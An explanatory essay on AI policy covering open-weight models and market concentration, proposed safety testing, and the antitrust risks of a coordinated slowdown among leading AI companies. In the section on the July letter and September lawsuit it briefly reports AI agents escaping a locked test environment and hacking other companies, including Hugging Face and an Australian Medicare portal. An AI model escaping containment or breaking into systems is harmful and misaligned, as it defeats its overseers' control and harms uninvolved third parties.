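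A fault in a model used by a third of hospitals would affect all of those hospitals. Widely available weights don't always prevent this, because 30 companies that adapt the same open-weight model may all inherit the same fault. Having models from several developers protects hospitals, and open weights help with that only if several developers publish good ones.

Konwinski argues that research should be open because safety comes from correcting errors. He says medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do advanced work only if a few companies let them.

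Companies need permission before they sell a drug or an airliner, so medicine and aviation are awkward examples for an opponent of approval to cite. Researchers in those fields can still publish their findings. Approval is harder to combine with open research in AI, because publishing a model's weights both shares the work with other researchers and releases the product.

### Lighter tests, appeals and mistakes that nobody can undo

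Supporters of testing would shorten the queue by exempting weaker models. If only two of the six models submitted each month were capable enough to need testing, an agency that could test five would have no backlog. Amodei would fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The number of submissions also depends on how the law treats updates. The FRONTIER Act counts a new feature as a substantial change if it requires a new risk assessment. This is a small burden when the developer only has to publish a report. If each such change needed approval, developers that update often could fill the queue by themselves.

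Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, doubts that small companies could pay for testing. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), he compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug companies design the approval rules for generic drugs. The comparison would be fair if the tests applied to everyone. But a $2 million test would cost little compared with training, so a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford the test. Miller's point is much stronger for a small company that adapts an existing model for a few thousand dollars. A law could address this by requiring tests of the original model and retests of an adapted version only if the changes might add a dangerous ability.

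A right of appeal makes it harder for officials to refuse a model for political reasons, and both congressional proposals include one. Its value depends on how quickly appeals are decided. Anthropic waited more than five months for a final ruling against the Pentagon's ban, and it had other products to sell in the meantime. A start-up with six months of cash might win its case too late to avoid bankruptcy.

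Developers also can't recall open weights once they publish them. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the June export order. If it had published the weights, people would have kept their copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act nominally covers modified versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It can't remove copies from other people's computers. With a hosted model, officials can wait for evidence of danger and then act, but with an open-weight model they can only prevent the harm before publication.

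This is the best argument for testing the most capable open models before release, but the benefit of blocking a release depends on the danger. If other developers publish equally capable models three months later, blocking one delays public access to its capabilities by about three months. That could be long enough for software companies to fix flaws that the model can exploit. The delay would help much less against a biological weapon if, as Amodei argues, preparing a defence takes years.

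### The letter of July 2026

The dispute over open weights became public after the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower cost, according to Axios. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of training on American models' outputs.

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter signed by 25 companies, Fortune reported. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allies against open models. But OpenAI then signed the letter, as did Google, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

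Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is largely about concentration. The signatories wrote that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

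Some opponents of a ban on open weights admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

Amodei answered three days later on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He also pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three narrower measures, each with its own effect on concentration:

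- **Chip controls.** The United States would stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. This would keep more of the world's compute in the United States and its allies, and limit what the Chinese state could build. It would also weaken the developers who publish many of the best open models.
- **Limits on distillation.** Amodei would act against "industrial-scale" operations. Because distillation helps followers keep up, a broad rule would help companies like Anthropic. A rule limited to large covert operations would do so less.
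- **Mandatory safety testing.** It would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The effect would depend on the queue, the exemptions and whether officials could refuse a release.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make AI safer, and said that testing should settle the question. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's security concerns credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. It preferred rules based on a model's abilities and risks to rules based on openness alone, which is close to Amodei's position on testing.

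### Who can train, adapt and run a model?

Open weights disperse power only if people can use them, which takes computers. Suppose that each chip costs $8,400 a month, the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Chips were scarce at the time, so smaller or older ones may cost much less. Suppose also that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10²¹ a month, and has 192 gigabytes of memory. These are the rough costs:

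| Task | Chips needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 38,000 for a month | $320 million |
| Adapt a model heavily, with 10²⁴ operations | 380 for a month | $3.2 million |
| Adapt a model lightly, with 10²¹ operations | The equivalent of one for 12 days | $3,200 |
| Run a model with a trillion parameters | A server with eight | $67,000 a month |
| Run a model with eight billion parameters | None beyond a good laptop | Electricity |

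The training figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which is partly why Konwinski puts the full cost of a frontier model in the billions. The trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. Six chips could hold it, but servers commonly have eight.

Publishing the weights greatly increases the number of organisations that can adapt or run a frontier model, but does little to increase the number that can train one from scratch. A hospital group with 5,000 staff could run the large model for about $13 a month per person, if one server could handle them all.

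Amodei claims that open weights shift the advantage to whoever has the most chips. A company with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies of the hospital's server. If AI's power comes from how much work it can do, the company is far more powerful than the hospital, even though both have the same model. The July letter's signatories partly conceded this when they asked policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers.

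But the large company would still have those 100,000 chips if the model were closed. If it also owned the model, it could decide whether the hospital could use it and at what price. Open weights remove that control but not the advantage in chips. Amodei is therefore right that open weights don't equalise power, but his argument doesn't show that closed models would spread it better.

Open weights shift money towards companies that sell or rent out chips, because customers who get the model for free still have to pay for computers. This may help explain why Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all signed the letter. The hospital still has more choice if it rents a server than if it rents a closed model, because it can take the same weights to another cloud company, and cloud computing is less concentrated than chips or frontier models. Almost everyone would still depend on Nvidia, but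 so do most users of closed models.

The hospital also gains independence at any scale, because nobody can withdraw its copy of the model, raise the price or suddenly change the model's behaviour. Criminals gain the same independence, and they can remove the safeguards.

### Who publishes the strongest open models?

Chinese companies dominate open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 laboratories each in China and the United States that were releasing high-quality open models in late 2025. Many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences, so they had much less influence.

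Users of open-weight models depend on a few publishers for new versions. A downloaded model keeps working, but it falls behind within months if its developer stops publishing. Having several competing publishers reduces this risk, though the Chinese government could restrict all Chinese publishers at once.

American limits on open weights could increase market concentration. If Congress required approval for open models but could enforce the rule only against American developers, Chinese publishers would face less competition, and American companies would either depend on them more or switch to closed models. If officials also banned the Chinese models, businesses that wanted the strongest AI would have to buy it from a few American companies. That risk is presumably why Amodei was so careful to reject a ban.

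Amodei criticised a ban because it would bind legitimate American businesses but not criminals, and his own testing proposal has a similar weakness. If American businesses could use only tested models, criminals could still download untested Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. If China doesn't cooperate, mandatory tests would cover American open models well and the strongest Chinese ones poorly.

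## Do agreements among leading AI companies protect the public or restrain competition?

Officials could slow AI development by holding models back, and the leading companies could also agree to slow down themselves. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, but if all the leaders slow down together, none of them loses much. Some people therefore see a joint slowdown as a valuable safety measure, while others call it a cartel.

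### How competition law would treat a joint slowdown

Under American law, Anthropic may decide on its own to delay a model for a year. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so the same delay could be illegal if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by explaining their reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might see a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

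Suppose four developers each spend $3 billion on a new model every year. If they all agree to release one every 18 months instead, each saves $1 billion a year and loses no customers to the others. Subscribers pay the same price and wait six months longer for each improvement. The companies would profit from this agreement whether or not they cared about safety.

A safety motive might not make the agreement legal, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people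 who never bought the product. But a company that loses must pay three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't. Lawyers may therefore advise against a pause that a court would have allowed.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Members of a price-fixing cartel face the same dilemma, since each is tempted to undercut the agreed price. If the cartel holds, its members gain at their customers' expense. A slowdown could benefit the public too, but only if the danger is real and the companies use the extra time to reduce it. Judges in an antitrust case are badly placed to decide whether either condition is met.

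The legal risk also depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. Felstead assesses several versions of this scheme, and a legal requirement to pause as an alternative:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
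| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test limits the others' output |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Law | Congress requires a pause when a model reaches a set level of ability | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

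A voluntary pause is the safest kind legally but the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

### From the July letter to the September lawsuit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. They included Amodei and OpenAI's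 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't call for an immediate one. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the government (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that the second step would need government support. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that he asked the government to "issue a narrow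 waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly supported the proposals. Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

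On 18 September four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to any company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption.

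The statements show that the companies' leaders favoured slowing down, but not that they made a deal. Altman wrote that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, which might refer to letting in outside evaluators. Harm will also be hard to prove, because nobody knows how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

An antitrust exemption now looks unlikely. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass one, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*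 reported that the companies had asked for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. That would go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver, which might let companies compare test results but not agree on release dates.

### Who would enforce the promises?

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

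Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that the signatories called the accord "morally binding". The accord recommends controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The accord creates little antitrust risk because it doesn't limit what anyone may build, but it also gives the public little protection.

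OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been meeting since July to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

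Two more proposals followed on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

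The other proposal came from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2.

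Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A limit on perplexity would restrict a company that relies on text prediction more than one that relies on reinforcement learning, so each company has a commercial interest in the choice of measure. The companies could agree on one without involving anyone from outside.

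| Proposal | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nobody, because it is a request to the government |
| Embedded evaluators, September | The company that invites them, unless a law requires them |
| White House commitment, September | Each company's board |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned for 2027 | A body that the companies create |
| Amodei's five principles, November | The government if Congress passes a law; until then, Anthropic |
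| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | The companies that agree to them |

### Is it a cartel?

Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson develops the charge in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He repeats the complaint that audits burden start-ups most, and adds that legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does, would cost Anthropic more. He notes that Amodei's September essay never mentions product liability. He also doubts the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggested as an embedded evaluator, because some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups.

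The criticism about liability is out of date. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. The concern about METR is harder to dismiss. METR published an investigation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that doesn't show it would be equally tough on Anthropic. It would help to have several groups with different funders do this work.

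Unlike Sacks, some critics want more AI regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic proposed a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to go public. His newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company have no power to fine it.

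Amodei had answered part of the cartel charge in August, when he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, like the small-company exemptions it supports, would slow the leaders and help challengers. If he is right, that version of pacing would be unlike most cartels. A cartel usually fails if outsiders can take its customers, so its members try to keep outsiders out, whereas a limit on the leaders alone would make it easier for outsiders to compete.

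Followers would gain less than this suggests. They could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, because the limit would apply to them once they reached the frontier. Those that distill the leaders' models might also slow down when the leaders do.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could therefore erase half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. On those figures, the delay is a real commercial sacrifice but makes the public only slightly safer.

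In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A long slowdown by American companies alone would mostly help Chinese ones, so Lifland wants an international agreement.

The other reply to the cartel charge is that the government can set the terms. If Congress imposed the limit, the companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with each other, and even the *Buist* plaintiffs would have little to object to. The companies could still influence the law. Görgen reports that Amodei brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a draft bill the day before the White House signing. But legislators would have to vote in public, and voters could replace them.

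### What if the leaders keep their best models for themselves?

Who gains from a slowdown depends on what the companies slow down. Suppose three leading developers agree to delay releasing new models by six months but let their own researchers use them immediately. Customers wait longer, and trailing companies have no new model to learn from, while the leaders use the unreleased models to build the next generation. The gap between the leaders' products and their competitors' might shrink even as the leaders' real advantage grew.

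If the leaders agree to wait before using new models for their own research but can sell them immediately, customers and followers lose nothing, and the leaders give up the advantage they would have gained from automated research. This version is much harder to explain as a plan to restrain competition.

Anthropic's current rules are closer to the first version. Amodei's November essay announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Its own researchers, however, need to wait only 14 days. If a follower is 90 days behind, 14 days offsets less than a sixth of the gap. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would offset two thirds to all of it.

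Anthropic has good reason to treat outsiders more strictly than its own staff, whom it can watch more easily than millions of customers. But an antitrust exemption that covered only delayed releases would protect the kind of slowdown that helps the leading companies most. Any exemption should therefore apply only if the companies also limit internal use and let an outside evaluator check that they do.

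### What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Amodei supports Hassabis's idea for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and their fees help fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

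FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was not independent enough. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they studied, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid at least $250 for that gap instead of $125.

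In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 firms. The association then gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, and the board of its successor, FINRA, also has a public majority. Outside economists had spotted the pattern, and antitrust law helped to end it. A broad antitrust exemption for AI companies would remove that protection.

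Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants. Chief executives see each other's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees judged INPO largely successful in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Each company knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

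The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had the backing of a government regulator. INPO had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to improve, with little success. Senior managers left only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO depends on money and some staff from the companies it inspects, and it keeps its plant grades private. In 1992 an appeals court let the commission withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group.

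AI companies share the nuclear industry's fear that one company's accident will hurt them all, but they compete with one another as securities dealers did. In 1979 most electricity companies sold power in separate areas at regulated prices, so cooperating on safety did little to reduce competition. An AI standards body would bring together companies that compete for the same subscribers. Oversight by an agency like the SEC is therefore more important for AI, but the Standards Authority may not have it, since Altman told staff that the companies would have to create the body without the government.

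### What antitrust experts recommend

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needs special legal protection. The Chamber lobbies for American businesses, many of which buy AI and few of which develop models. It chose the experts but says they come from across the political spectrum.

In the published answers, most respondents opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public. A third wanted guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Only one respondent was open to an exemption.

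There is little guidance at the moment because the agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to replace them, according to the Mercatus Center. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells it whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like this one allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. But a letter doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit.

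An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. That exemption didn't cover price-fixing or discussions of future competitive plans. A similar exemption for AI would let companies warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models and compare safety tests. It would not let them agree on when to train or release new models, so a joint pause would need a separate law.
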